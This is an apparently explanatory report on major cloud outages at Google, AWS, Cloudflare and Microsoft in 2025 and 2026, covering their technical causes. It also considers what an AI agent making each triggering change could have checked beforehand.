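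Access and Gateway fail closed by design, because letting people in without checking who they are would defeat their purpose. For Turnstile, its test for telling people from bots, Cloudflare instead used emergency switches to skip some checks so that visitors could continue, accepting that an attacker might be able to reuse a valid pass. WARP had an emergency override to disconnect users' devices from the service, but it also depended on Workers KV and did not work.

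Cloudflare's teams noticed separate failures at first and traced them to Workers KV at 18:06 UTC, 14 minutes after opening the first incident. They then began moving important data to another store, but the outside provider recovered before they finished. Services began to return at 20:23 and, as they refilled their local copies, sent enough requests to hit the store's rate limits. Devices trying to reconnect had also overloaded some Cloudflare locations, including São Paulo and Atlanta, and slowed ordinary web traffic there.

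Robinson and Trautmann explain in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* that Workers KV stored everything with two outside companies from its launch in 2018, so it could survive the loss of one. Keeping the two copies consistent was difficult, and one provider had frequent problems. Earlier in 2025, Cloudflare moved to a single provider as a temporary step while it built its own storage. Cloudflare knew about this dependency and the added risk when it made the decision. After the outage it could not quickly bring the old provider back, because the infrastructure was gone and the code was out of date.

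Cloudflare then built a second store on its own machines and moved data to it gradually, starting with its internal services. During testing, engineers found that a customer who saved a value and immediately read it back from the same location sometimes got the old one. Cloudflare had never promised that such a read would return the new value, but some customers' programs relied on it. The engineers briefly rolled back the change and then wrote a test that saved and read the same few keys in quick succession. The test measured how often the problem occurred and helped them design and verify a fix.

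Customers of other companies also learned that they depended on Google. Grafana Cloud (2025), a monitoring service, warned that the outage might affect all its components, including those hosted on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

### What an agent writing the policy could have seen

It is unclear who or what wrote the policy. In its preliminary account, Google blamed an "invalid automated quota update", but after the outage it froze "manual policy pushes". An agent could have been assigned either the automated update or a manual push.

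The blank fields were the one fault in the agent's own work. Google called them unintended, so an agent could have noticed them by comparing the finished policy with its instructions, without knowing anything about Service Control. But it might have seen the blanks and thought they were harmless, since a blank in a settings file often means "use the default value". If the database accepted the policy without an error, that would have seemed to confirm it.

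Finding the fault in the code would have been much harder. Google did not say which team owned the new checks, but in a company of its size the person who wrote a policy would probably not be the programmer who wrote the code that reads it. An agent with access to that code could have searched for where each field was used and seen that the code did not handle blanks. Without access, it could have looked for an existing policy that used the same checks. If there were none, the code might never have run on live data. Hochstein asks whether this was the first such policy since the release, but Google's report does not include the answer.

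The agent's biggest problem would have been that it could not test the change in one region first, because a policy written to one region's database reached all of them within seconds. It would have needed a separate test copy of Service Control with the new code installed. Without one, it could have filled in the blank fields, or asked the code's owners what a blank would do before saving the policy.

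## Amazon Web Services, October 2025: automation erased the address of a database service

Late on 19 October 2025, an automated system at AWS deleted the internet addresses of DynamoDB in Northern Virginia, the region where a wrong input had stopped S3 in 2017. DynamoDB, a database service that customers rent, also stores records for many of AWS's own services. AWS restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the region took about fourteen and a half hours to recover.

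The messaging app Signal was down for hours and Amazon's video and music streaming also failed, according to heise's *AWS Outage* (2025). Entropic Thoughts repeated stories, unverified by its author, that people were trapped in sleeping pods and that smart locks opened only with a physical key.

Most of the details come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) and from a talk Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Two copies of the same program followed their rules, but in an order the programmers had not expected. Neither the summary nor the talk mentions a mistaken command or a faulty setting.

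### One program plans, three programs apply

DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region. When a customer's program looks up the service's name, DNS returns the address of one of them, chosen at random but weighted toward those that can handle more traffic. The right weights change whenever AWS adds servers or equipment fails, so AWS updates the DNS records automatically.

A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, a text file that lists them and the weight each should have. Other programs, called Enactors, apply the plans through Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. AWS runs three Enactors in each region, in separate groups of data centres. All three do the same job, so the work continues if one fails.

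DynamoDB has several endpoints, which are the names that customers' programs connect to. A worker must hold an endpoint's lock before changing its records, so only one worker changes an endpoint at a time. A worker that finds the lock taken waits and tries again. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but this system has to work when DynamoDB is down, so it keeps them in Route 53.

To apply a plan, a worker builds a complete new set of records next to the old one, then points the endpoint to the new set. Old sets stay for a while in case engineers want to switch back. Because old sets would eventually use up the space for records in Route 53, the worker then runs a clean-up that deletes much older sets.

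Before starting on a plan, each worker checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It makes this check only once, then applies the plan to all the endpoints.

### The race between two workers

A race condition is a fault that appears only when separate programs act in a particular order. The plan numbers below are invented, as they were in Howard's talk.

1. The slow worker picks up plan 110. The last plan applied was 109, so the check passes.
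2. The slow worker tries to update the main endpoint, but another worker holds the lock. It waits and tries again, and fails several times in a row.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner writes plans 111 to 145.
4. The fast worker applies plan 145 to every endpoint, including the main one, and starts the clean-up.
5. The slow worker finally gets the lock and points the main endpoint to plan 110.
6. The clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is 35 versions behind. The main endpoint now leads to no addresses at all.

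AWS's summary gave "unusually high delays" as the cause, which Howard later called too vague. Workers often have to wait for a lock, but normally the failed attempts are spread among them. This time the same worker repeatedly failed to get the lock, and waiting before each new attempt put it further behind.

The designers knew that a worker might sometimes replace a new plan with a slightly older one, which did no harm because a worker would soon apply a newer plan. They did not foresee that a worker might apply a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it while customers were using it.

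The lock did not prevent this, because it controls which worker may write but not whether that worker's plan is still current. Route 53 also applies each batch of changes as a transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. This prevents a plan from being partly applied, but it did not stop plan 110, which was complete.

### Why the next plan did not repair the damage

Plan 146 should soon have fixed the endpoint, and Howard said AWS would then have recovered very quickly. But AWS had also given its engineers a rollback record, which points to the plan in use before the current one.

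To apply plan 146, a worker had to point the endpoint to plan 146 and the rollback record to plan 110 in the same transaction. Plan 110 no longer existed, and the code could not handle a rollback record that pointed to nothing. The transaction failed, so the endpoint stayed empty. Every worker failed the same way on every new plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that had to interact to cause the outage, all of which AWS had added to make the system more reliable.

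| Mechanism | Purpose | Part in the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers | Continue if one worker fails | Two workers applied plans of very different ages |
| Locks | Make the order of changes easier to follow | The slow worker waited until its plan was out of date |
| Clean-up | Avoid running out of space for records | It deleted the plan in use |
| Transactions | Avoid half-finished changes | One impossible change blocked the whole repair |
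| Rollback record | Return quickly to an earlier plan | It had to point to a plan that no longer existed |

Clean-up jobs are a risk elsewhere too, and one at Cloudflare caused an outage in 2026.

### Was the race obvious?

The race is much easier to see in a list of six steps than it was in the running system, though Entropic Thoughts reported hearing after the outage that it "sounds obvious". Howard said that engineers could run an ordinary test a million times without producing the sequence that triggers the race. If the test did fail once, they might blame the test environment and run the test again.

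A model checker is better suited to this kind of fault. Engineers write a simplified description of the system and a rule that it must never break, and the tool searches the possible orders of events for one that breaks the rule. Younas (2025) used this method to reproduce a simplified version of the race from AWS's public summary. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (muratbuffalo, 2025) translates that model into TLA+, a language for such descriptions, with ChatGPT's help. Both modelers already knew which steps had collided, so their work shows that a small model can reproduce the race, but not that AWS would have thought to build one beforehand.

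AWS had formal models of other parts of DynamoDB but not of this part. When it built one in TLA+ after the outage, it found that the original design was correct. Programmers had introduced the fault later, through small changes to the code. Surfing Complexity points out that a model made at design time would not have found it. To find it, AWS would have had to compare the model with the code each time the code changed, which has been too laborious for most teams.

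After the outage, AWS used its AI assistant, Amazon Q, to make that comparison. Amazon Q found several differences between the model and the code. Some were only simplifications in the model, but others led to the race. It was less reliable at reading the logs. It reported the first failure at 11:49:33 pm Pacific time, over a minute after the outage had begun, because it had found an effect instead of the cause. The result still helped engineers narrow down where to look.

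### 11:48 pm to 2:40 am: no route to DynamoDB

AWS divides the outage into three partly overlapping periods. In the first, programs in Northern Virginia could not make new connections to DynamoDB. Customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies, but the copies fell behind.

The team responsible for DNS received hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly to the cause, but engineers took 15 minutes to find it among the others. The team had labelled the DNS records with long strings of random characters, which made them hard to follow at night. Many of the team's recovery tools also needed a working Enactor, because nobody had planned for the Enactor itself to fail.

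By 12:38 am the engineers knew that DNS was the problem. They repaired some of their tools first, which sped up the rest of the work, and restored the records at 2:25 am. Unlike Facebook's DNS servers in 2021, Route 53 had kept replying, with valid answers that contained no addresses. Resolvers stored these empty answers and used them until they expired, so some customers had to wait up to 15 minutes longer.

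The failure reached customers in other regions through sign-in. Some could not log in to AWS's console. Customers in every region who signed in to the Redshift data warehouse with a common type of AWS account could not run queries, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia.

AWS's support centre moved to another region as designed, but it still locked out legitimate users. It checks accounts with another system and can skip the check if that system returns an error. This time the system returned incorrect responses instead of errors, so the support centre accepted them.

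### 2:25 am to 1:50 pm: swamped by its own backlog

Servers already rented through EC2 kept running, as they had in 2017, but customers could not start new ones. AWS had known for at least ten years that a DynamoDB failure could spread to other services. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a failure that did so in the same region in September 2015.

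The DropletWorkflow Manager tracks the physical machines that host customers' servers. It holds a lease on each machine, a temporary claim that it renews by checking the machine every few minutes. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so they failed during the outage and the leases gradually expired. EC2 does not start new servers on a machine without a lease.

When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew the leases on a very large number of machines at once. To illustrate the failure with invented figures, suppose the manager can set up 100 leases a minute and each attempt expires after ten minutes. It can handle 500 waiting machines in five minutes, but if 5,000 are waiting, it finishes 1,000 in time and the other 4,000 attempts expire. The manager then queues a new attempt for each of those machines behind the expired ones. If it does not discard the expired attempts, it spends the next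 40 minutes on them, and by then the new ones have expired too.

Engineers call this congestive collapse, in which a system works as hard as it can but completes almost nothing. Restoring DynamoDB removed the original fault, but the queue alone was now enough to keep the manager from recovering. The muratbuffalo article calls the DNS defect "only the trigger" and attributes the scale of the outage to deeper weaknesses.

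AWS had no established procedure for this situation, so engineers worked cautiously and tried several fixes. At 4:14 am they limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 am the manager had leases on every machine in the region.

The backlog then reached Network Manager, which sends each new server the settings it needs to communicate with other machines. Network Manager had to process hours of delayed changes, so until 10:36 am new servers could start without a working network connection. Engineers had also limited how many requests EC2 would accept, and they removed the last of those limits at 1:50 pm.

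### 5:30 am to 2:09 pm: healthy load balancers removed from service

The unconnected servers disrupted AWS's Network Load Balancer, which uses a separate system to check the health of its equipment and remove the addresses of failing parts from DNS. That system put new servers into use before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. The system removed their addresses from DNS, restored them when a later check passed, and removed them again when checks failed.

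This constant switching overloaded the checking system, which delayed its checks and caused it to move traffic away from whole groups of data centres. Some customers' remaining load balancers could not carry the traffic. At 9:36 am engineers turned off the automatic moves and returned all the healthy equipment to service.

AWS load balancers keep publishing their addresses if all of them fail their checks, according to a talk by two members of the load-balancing team, which Kazuya also transcribed. By default, only total failure triggers this safeguard, so it probably gave little protection here, where only some of the checks were failing at any moment.

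Other services needed both new servers and load balancers. AWS's Lambda lost some of its internal servers when load balancer checks failed, and could not replace them because EC2 was still impaired. Redshift's automation tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but stalled waiting for new ones. AWS dates the end of the outage to 2:20 pm on 20 October, but finished repairing customers' Redshift clusters at 4:05 the next morning.

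### What AWS promised and what it has done

AWS switched off the DNS automation in every region on the morning of the outage, because the same race could have happened in any of them. The existing records stayed in place, and DynamoDB could run for a while without adding capacity. Howard said engineers had fixed the race and tested the fix by 22 October, installed it in one region by 24 October, and restarted the automation worldwide by 28 October. Neither he nor AWS's summary described the fix.

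AWS also promised to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail, to test how the DropletWorkflow Manager recovers, and to make EC2's network systems accept less work as their queues grow. AWS does not appear to have reported since whether it has made these changes.

In July 2026, AWS's list of reports on major failures had no event newer than the October 2025 outage. AWS lists only its broadest failures, so this is weak evidence that the fixes work. The list goes back to 2011, and at least 11 of its 18 events happened in the Northern Virginia region.

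Howard also described longer-term work to divide DynamoDB into cells, each with its own DNS name and DNS automation. AWS had planned this before the outage. The work depends partly on customers updating the software they use to connect.

The team was also considering a separate, slower path for routine plans. Most new plans came from added capacity or shifts in traffic, which could safely take hours to apply, and Howard said the race would never have appeared if the Planner had written fewer plans. But a fast path used only in emergencies might fail when AWS needed it, whereas the current system is constantly in use.

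### Why an agent faces the same problem

Nobody issued the harmful change in this outage, although the load-balancing team said that people changing live systems are by far the most common cause of outages. Each worker acted on information that had been true when it started but that the other worker had since made wrong. The slow worker had confirmed that plan 110 was newer than the last plan applied. The fast worker had just moved every endpoint to plan 145, so it could treat much older plans as unused.

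Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents, which read something's state in one step and act on it in a later one, assuming it has not changed. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, and calls an action stale if it was valid when the agent chose it but the screen changed before the action took effect.

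A long delay was unusual for AWS's workers but is normal for an agent, which may spend minutes reasoning between reading a setting and changing it, and longer if a person has to approve the change. If several agents manage the same system, each has more opportunities to change a setting that another has already checked.

Even if an agent checks again just before it acts, another program can make a change between the check and the action. To prevent this, the system that receives the change has to check the condition and make the change in one step. AWS already did this for its locks by starting each transaction with a step that succeeded only if the worker still held the lock. Adding a test of the plan's age to that transaction would have kept the slow worker from applying plan 110.

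The clean-up needed a different test. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to guard an agent's changes. One stops the change if the version number has changed since the agent last looked. The other checks whether the facts that make the change safe still hold. In the paper's example, an agent reads that a copy of some data has passed validation and then wants to put it into use. A routine audit note and a failed validation both change the version number, but only the failed validation makes the copy unsafe to use.

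Plan 110 was old, so comparing version numbers could only have confirmed that the clean-up should delete it. The clean-up needed to check whether an endpoint still pointed to the plan at the moment of deletion.

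## Cloudflare, November 2025 to February 2026: three outages after the lessons of 2019

After its worldwide outage in July 2019, Cloudflare replaced the library that matched text patterns and promised to release firewall rules in stages. It then went more than six years without losing most of its traffic again. Between November 2025 and February 2026, changes to other parts of its network caused three outages. The 2019 repair still worked, since none of the three involved a slow text pattern. But Cloudflare still released many other settings all at once through Quicksilver, a settings database that it ran on every server in 330 cities.

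### 18 November 2025: a permission change made a file too long

Cloudflare gives requests a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent them. Customers use the scores to decide which visitors to block. A machine learning model calculates the score from traits of the request, called features, and a file lists the features the model uses. Because bot operators change their methods quickly, a query rebuilt the file every five minutes and Cloudflare sent each new version to all its servers.

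*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), by the company's chief executive, traces the failure to ClickHouse, the database that supplied the list. ClickHouse splits each large table among many machines. Users query a combined table in a section called "default", while the pieces are in another called "r0". Users could already read the pieces indirectly, but did not see them when they asked which tables and columns existed.

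At 11:05 UTC, engineers began to make this access explicit. To improve security, they wanted queries to run under each user's own account instead of a shared one, so that they could set finer limits and keep one user's bad query from affecting others. The change worked as intended, and users could now see the columns in both sections.

The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying which section to look in. For a table with the columns "browser" and "country", it would have returned "browser, country" before the change and "browser, browser, country, country" afterwards. Whoever wrote the query had assumed that the results would include only the default section.

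The proxy, the program that handles visitors' requests, reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 the model used. When a file with more than 200 entries arrived, the proxy detected the problem, but its code used a command that stops the program on any error, so visitors got an error page.

The published numbers do not fully explain how the file exceeded the limit of 200 features. Prince wrote at one point that the file doubled and at another that the rows more than doubled, but doubling 60 features gives only 120. To pass 200, the rows must have more than tripled, unless the file already held more than the 60 features in use.

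Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one at the time. The new proxy returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. As a result, customers of the old proxy who blocked suspected bots also blocked many real people. Those who did not use the scores saw no effect.

### Why engineers suspected an attack

The engineers were gradually updating permissions on the database machines. Each time the query ran, it produced a bad file if the machine had the new permissions and a good one if it did not. Cloudflare's network failed when a bad file arrived and recovered when a good one replaced it. Internal errors do not usually come and go like this, but an attack that varied in strength might cause the same pattern.

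Two other things suggested an attack. Cloudflare's status page failed at the same time, although an outside company hosted it and it had no connection to Cloudflare's network. This was a coincidence, but some engineers thought an attacker had targeted both. Cloudflare had also recently faced a series of very large attacks from a group of hijacked machines called Aisuru.

An automatic test detected the problem at 11:31. Engineers spent the next hour and a half on Workers KV, Cloudflare's storage product, because its errors were the first symptom they saw, and they tried moving traffic and limiting accounts. By 13:37, about two hours after the test detected the problem, they were confident that the feature file was to blame. In 2019, engineers had found the faulty component in 18 minutes. At 14:24 they stopped new versions of the file from going out, then put an earlier version in the delivery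 queue and restarted the proxy. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

The permission change was rolled out in stages, but this did little to limit the damage because the first few database machines to receive it could produce a file used worldwide. A staged rollout limits damage only if the output of the changed machines is limited too. In this case, the staging made the fault intermittent, which made the cause harder to find.

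### Login and storage failed with it

Workers KV sent its requests through the proxy, so it failed too. Access, the login product, depended on both the proxy and Workers KV. A Workers KV failure had already brought Access down five months earlier, during the Google outage. People who were already signed in stayed signed in, but most new logins failed until engineers let Workers KV and Access bypass the new proxy at about 13:05.

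Turnstile did not load either, so customers who were not already signed in could not reach their control panel. The control panel recovered at 13:10 but failed again from 14:40 to 15:30, after the repair, because a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded it. Requests that succeeded were slow for a time because Cloudflare's debugging tools used a lot of processor time to record details of every error.

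Cloudflare later reported that its security systems kept some of its staff from the tools they needed, in this outage and the next one.

### 5 December 2025: switching off a test tool

In early December, researchers disclosed a critical flaw in React, an open-source tool that many websites use. Cloudflare's firewall could block attacks that exploited the flaw, but only if it read enough of each request. The proxy held the first 128 kilobytes of a request in memory for inspection, and Cloudflare decided to raise this to one megabyte, the default limit in a popular system built on React (Cloudflare, 2025). The change was urgent, but engineers released it in stages.

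During the rollout, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool at the time and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off through the global configuration system, which sends changes to all servers within seconds instead of in stages. Cloudflare had begun reviewing that system after the November outage but had not finished.

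A firewall rule has a filter, which selects requests, and an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" makes the proxy run another set of rules. The test tool used an execute rule to try out draft rules, and engineers turned that rule off with a kill switch, a setting that disables a rule quickly.

The kill switch worked, and the proxy skipped the rule. The proxy then collected the results of all the rules. For each execute rule, its code looked up a record of what the second set of rules had found. The skipped rule had no such record, so the code failed and the visitor got an error. Cloudflare had used the kill switch many times and followed its written procedure, but had never used the switch on an execute rule before. The mistake had been in the code for years.

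The outage lasted from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC and affected customers who were on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's standard firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The new proxy did not have the fault because it is written in Rust, which prevents this kind of mistake. In November, however, the new proxy had crashed while the old one kept running, so neither was safer in general.

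Automatic alarms led engineers to declare an incident after three minutes. Although they identified the cause quickly, they did not reverse the change until 09:11.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends kill switches, because systems eventually behave in unexpected ways and operators then need as many ways as possible to change them. A similar switch ended Cloudflare's 2019 outage. But a kill switch makes the program run code that it rarely runs, and an engineer in an emergency may be the first person to try it.

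An agent given this task would have had an approved procedure and a record of successes. Testing the change on one machine running the old proxy would have triggered the error on the first request. The agent could also have asked whether anyone had used the switch on this type of rule before. At CrowdStrike, the same question would have revealed that field 21 was being used for the first time.

### 20 February 2026: an empty value that meant "everything"

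Some customers own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and have Cloudflare advertise them through BGP. When a customer wanted to stop, Cloudflare's staff removed the block by hand. Engineers considered this risky and wrote an automatic job to replace it, as part of the programme Cloudflare began after the 2025 outages. The job removed blocks that customers were still using (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

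The job regularly requested from an internal service a list of the blocks waiting to be deleted. Its request included a parameter named "pending_delete" with no value, apparently because the programmer thought including the parameter was enough. The service treated the empty parameter as missing and returned every block, as it did for any request without the parameter. The job then began deleting all of them, along with the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products.

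Many programs treat an empty filter as a request for everything. If a shopper on a clothing website selects no colour, the site helpfully shows clothes in every colour. The same rule is dangerous when another program deletes whatever the search returns. Either program could have prevented the mistaken deletions, the service by rejecting an empty value or the job by checking that each block was due for deletion.

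The job started at 17:56 UTC and worked through the blocks one after another until an engineer stopped it at 18:46. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer blocks. At that pace it would have withdrawn them all in a little over three hours. Traffic for the withdrawn blocks had no route, so connections failed. Cloudflare noticed because the website for its own DNS resolver, 1.1.1.1, started to return errors, although the resolver kept working.

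The slow pace saved three quarters of the blocks, but nothing measured the result of each step, so this was not a staged rollout. Cloudflare has since promised a circuit breaker that stops the process when blocks disappear too quickly or when too many disappear. AWS added a similar protection after its S3 outage in 2017.

At 19:19, Cloudflare told customers that they could advertise their blocks again through the control panel. This worked only for customers who had lost the advertisement but kept their other settings. Laravel, which hosts web applications, could not use it because its blocks were locked as "Withdrawn" and only Cloudflare could unlock them (Laravel, 2026). Cloudflare restored about 800 blocks by 20:30. The other 300 had also lost their settings, so engineers had to resend them to every machine, which took until 23:03.

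Tuber and Trumic say the outage lasted six hours and seven minutes, but their timeline covers five hours and seven minutes. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) notes that an independent outage tracker uses the shorter figure.

Before the release, engineers successfully tested the steps a customer would take to remove a block. They did not test the job running on its own, and the data in their test system was not realistic enough to reveal the fault. An agent that wrote or reviewed the job could have sent its request to the live service without deleting anything and counted the blocks it returned. The job was meant to remove only a few blocks, so a list of all 4,306 would have been suspicious.

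### The programme to slow configuration down

Cloudflare had announced the programme, "Code Orange: Fail Small", on 19 December 2025 and gave it priority over all other work. Its main aim was to release settings in the same stages as software. Each team would decide which measurements show success for its service and how quickly to widen the release. Cloudflare set a deadline of the end of March 2026.

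The programme did not go smoothly. Cloudflare's *post mortem* page lists an incident on 22 January, when an error in an automated routing policy made a router in Miami advertise addresses it should not have. One of the programme's own improvements then caused the February outage. Tuber and Trumic report that teams were already building staged tests and better checks for the address service, but released the new job before these were ready. A person deleting blocks by hand would probably have noticed the problem long before reaching 1,100, so automating a dangerous manual task makes it safer only if limits are in place first.

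On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced that the programme was complete. Its engineers had built a tool called Snapstone, which packages configuration changes and releases them step by step. Teams could do this before, but each had to build much of it for itself, and many had not. Snapstone handles both data files, like the one in November, and single switches, like the one in December.

Programs now also keep the last file they could read, which in November would have left the bot scores slightly out of date. They fail open or closed only if they have no earlier file.

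Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. The system that runs customers' own programs receives updates more than 50 times a week. Non-paying customers get each update first, so an undiscovered fault mainly affects them.

Cloudflare wrote that this work would have prevented the November and December outages. The claim is credible because the new proxy would have rejected the November file and either fault would have appeared on only a small share of traffic. Cloudflare made no such claim about the February outage, and it did not say whether the circuit breaker and quick rollback promised for the address service were ready. Its promise of gradual release covered its internal changes but not necessarily the settings that customers change themselves.

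### What has tested it since

By early December 2026, Cloudflare had reported no further global outage. The Financial Express list of the year's major cloud failures, published in mid-November, includes only one from Cloudflare, the February outage.

Smaller faults continued. Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) describes a problem with the certificates that browsers use to verify a website's identity. Some certificates came with a faulty set of supporting certificates, so some visitors could not connect. This configuration fault affected only some sites. Cloudflare fixed it on 3 June, but it returned on 5 June and took about ten hours to fix again. A hardware failure in Dallas the next day lasted 20 minutes and affected only that location.

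The control panel and the programming interface failed several times, including on 12 June, according to Exame's *A internet caiu?* (2026). They failed again on 26 November, for 2 hours and 13 minutes according to APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare outage on Nov 26, 2026* (2026). Cloudflare (2026) stated that cached files and the security features on its network were not affected, and reported another such failure on 1 December. It did not give causes in its notices. In each case the control plane failed and the data plane kept working, which is how Cloudflare wants failures to be contained, but customers could not change their settings.

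Public reports of outages can also be wrong. On 3 September, many users complained on Downdetector, but Cloudflare told IBTimes Australia that its services were operating normally (*Cloudflare Down?*, 2026).

Seven months without a global outage is weak evidence that the programme works, because Cloudflare had gone more than six years without one while sending settings everywhere at once. A bad change that Snapstone stopped early would be better evidence, but the company has not yet described one.

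### Do attackers justify instant delivery?

Cloudflare sends out security settings quickly to get ahead of attackers, and it has less and less time to do so. *The Internet Brief #2* (João, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found an AI system that turns security patches into working attacks without human help. Customers also expect speed. *Cloudflare* (outages.live, 2026) records that the company opened an incident on 25 November 2026 because some customer firewall settings were arriving late.

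But speed would have protected nobody in most of Cloudflare's outages.

| Outage | Change that started it | Did it need to be fast? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | A new firewall rule | No, it was a routine improvement |
| November 2025 | A database permission | No, but the file it spoiled was meant to travel quickly |
| December 2025 | Switching off a test tool | No, although it was part of an urgent repair |
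| February 2026 | An automatic clean-up job | No |

In December, the engineers released the urgent change slowly but used the fast system for an unimportant change to the test tool. They probably did so because the change seemed harmless, and such changes get the least scrutiny. If operators may use the fast system whenever they like, they will use it for convenience as well as for emergencies.

November is the hardest case, because a delay in updating the bot file gives bots an advantage. Even so, a short trial in a few locations would have caught the bad file, and the model could have used the previous version in the meantime. A new file arrived every five minutes, so the trial would have had to finish within that time or skip some versions. The servers could also have checked the file when they received it, which would have added almost no delay.

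The record somewhat understates the benefit of speed, because everyone sees an outage and nobody can count the attacks that a fast rule prevented. Cloudflare's protection against the SharePoint flaw in 2019 was a real benefit. João, a former Cloudflare employee, notes that companies now patch in a hurry and that this caused some outages in November 2026. Faster attacks will put more pressure on operators to skip rollout stages. Operators could keep most of the benefit by sending rules that block a current attack through a fast route, with automatic checks on arrival, and everything else through a slower one. They would still have to decide under pressure which changes deserve the fast route.

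### What an agent changing the permission could have seen

An agent asked to make the database access explicit would have seen a sensible security change with a gradual rollout. The permissions gave users no new data, since they could already read the tables. Nothing in the task referred to bots, the proxy or customers' websites. The permission change led to the crash through a query, a file, a delivery system and a limit, which probably belonged to more than one team.

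The agent could have found the first link without knowing about the others. The change would make more columns visible, so the agent could have looked for programs that request lists of columns. ClickHouse can log the queries it receives, and the agent could have searched that log for column requests that did not name a section. It could then have run each one on a spare machine with the old and the new permissions and compared the results. The query for the feature file would have returned extra rows under the new permissions.

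It would then have had to decide whether the extra rows mattered. Many programs ignore duplicates, and the search might have turned up dozens of similar queries. To learn that this one was dangerous, the agent would have had to find the program that used the query's results, follow that program's file to the proxy, and find the limit of 200 in the proxy's code. An agent with access to all of Cloudflare's code might have done this faster than a person, but one with access only to the database could not have traced the file to the proxy.

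Once it had found a query whose answer would change, however, it could have stopped tracing and either asked the owner whether duplicates were acceptable or added the section name to the query before changing the permission. Either would have taken a few minutes.

After the change, the agent would probably have watched the database, which was healthy. The first errors appeared more than 15 minutes later, in another system, and then came and went. While engineers looked for an attacker, the agent would have had no reason to suspect its own change. If it had known that the files came from its database, it could have compared the times of the bad files with the machines that built them and seen that only updated machines produced them. Reversing the permissions change would probably have produced good files again within five minutes.

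## Microsoft, October 2025 and November 2026: faults that appeared after the checks had passed

A staged rollout protects users only if a bad change causes problems while the operator is still watching the first machines. Two large outages at Microsoft involved changes that passed every check and caused problems later. In October 2025, servers accepted a new configuration, passed their health checks and then crashed. In November 2026, code that had run worldwide for more than three months stopped Exchange Online, the service behind work and school Outlook accounts, for almost 24 hours.

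### October 2025: servers that crashed after accepting a configuration

Azure Front Door receives visitors' requests to websites and apps, including many that run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and passes them to the right application through servers in cities around the world. When many of these servers failed on 29 October 2025, thousands of customers' websites became very slow, according to InfoQ (2025). So did Xbox Live, Microsoft 365 and the Azure Portal, where customers manage their cloud services. A status notice reproduced in Centrilogic's *Azure Front Door* (2025) also lists services ranging from databases to virtual desktops.

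In the review that InfoQ quotes, Microsoft blamed an "inadvertent tenant configuration change". A tenant is one customer's separate space in a shared system. The wording suggests that someone changed a setting by mistake. *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, a reconstruction on a personal blog, says instead that different versions of Front Door's control plane processed customers' configurations and generated metadata (data describing those configurations) that was incompatible with the servers' software. On this account, every customer's settings could have been valid. Microsoft later wrote of an "incompatible configuration", which fits the blog's version.

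When an operator updates a program in stages, the old and new versions run at the same time. A test that uses only the new version can therefore miss a fault that occurs only when both are running.

The servers did not crash when they received the metadata. To see how a crash can be delayed, suppose a server loads a customer's new settings at noon and starts using them at once. It keeps the old settings for requests still in progress until a background job removes them five minutes later. A health check at 12:01 finds the server answering every request, so the rollout moves on to other cities. If the new settings contain something the background job cannot handle, the server crashes at 12:05.

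The blog also places the real fault in background clean-up, and attributes it to reference counts. A reference count tracks how many parts of a program still use a piece of data, so that the program can discard the data when no part uses it. If the count is wrong, the error does not show until the program acts on the count, when it may keep data it no longer needs or discard data it is still using.

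Front Door had a protection system that released configurations in several stages and was supposed to halt a bad one. Each stage looked healthy, so the system let the configuration through. A longer wait between stages would probably have caught this fault, because the clean-up was going to run anyway. A longer wait would not have caught the fault in Google's staged rollout of its quota code earlier that year, because the faulty code would not have run until a policy called for it.

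ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) recorded from outside Microsoft that servers across the whole network failed to load properly. According to Microsoft's statement in The Stack, the remaining servers received uneven shares of the traffic as failing ones dropped out, so customers had trouble even in regions where some equipment still worked.

### The saved version also needed repair

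Front Door keeps a "last known good" configuration, a saved copy of settings that have worked, for rollbacks. Microsoft blocked all further changes and began sending this copy to its servers. According to the blog, engineers first had to edit the copy by hand. This suggests it already contained the faulty metadata, presumably because the system had recorded the new configuration as good once the servers passed their checks.

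If the test that decides which versions to save ends before a fault causes harm, the system saves the faulty version as one to restore later. Operators can guard against this by keeping several older copies or by waiting hours before they label a version good. But restoring an older copy also removes every legitimate change that customers have made since it was saved.

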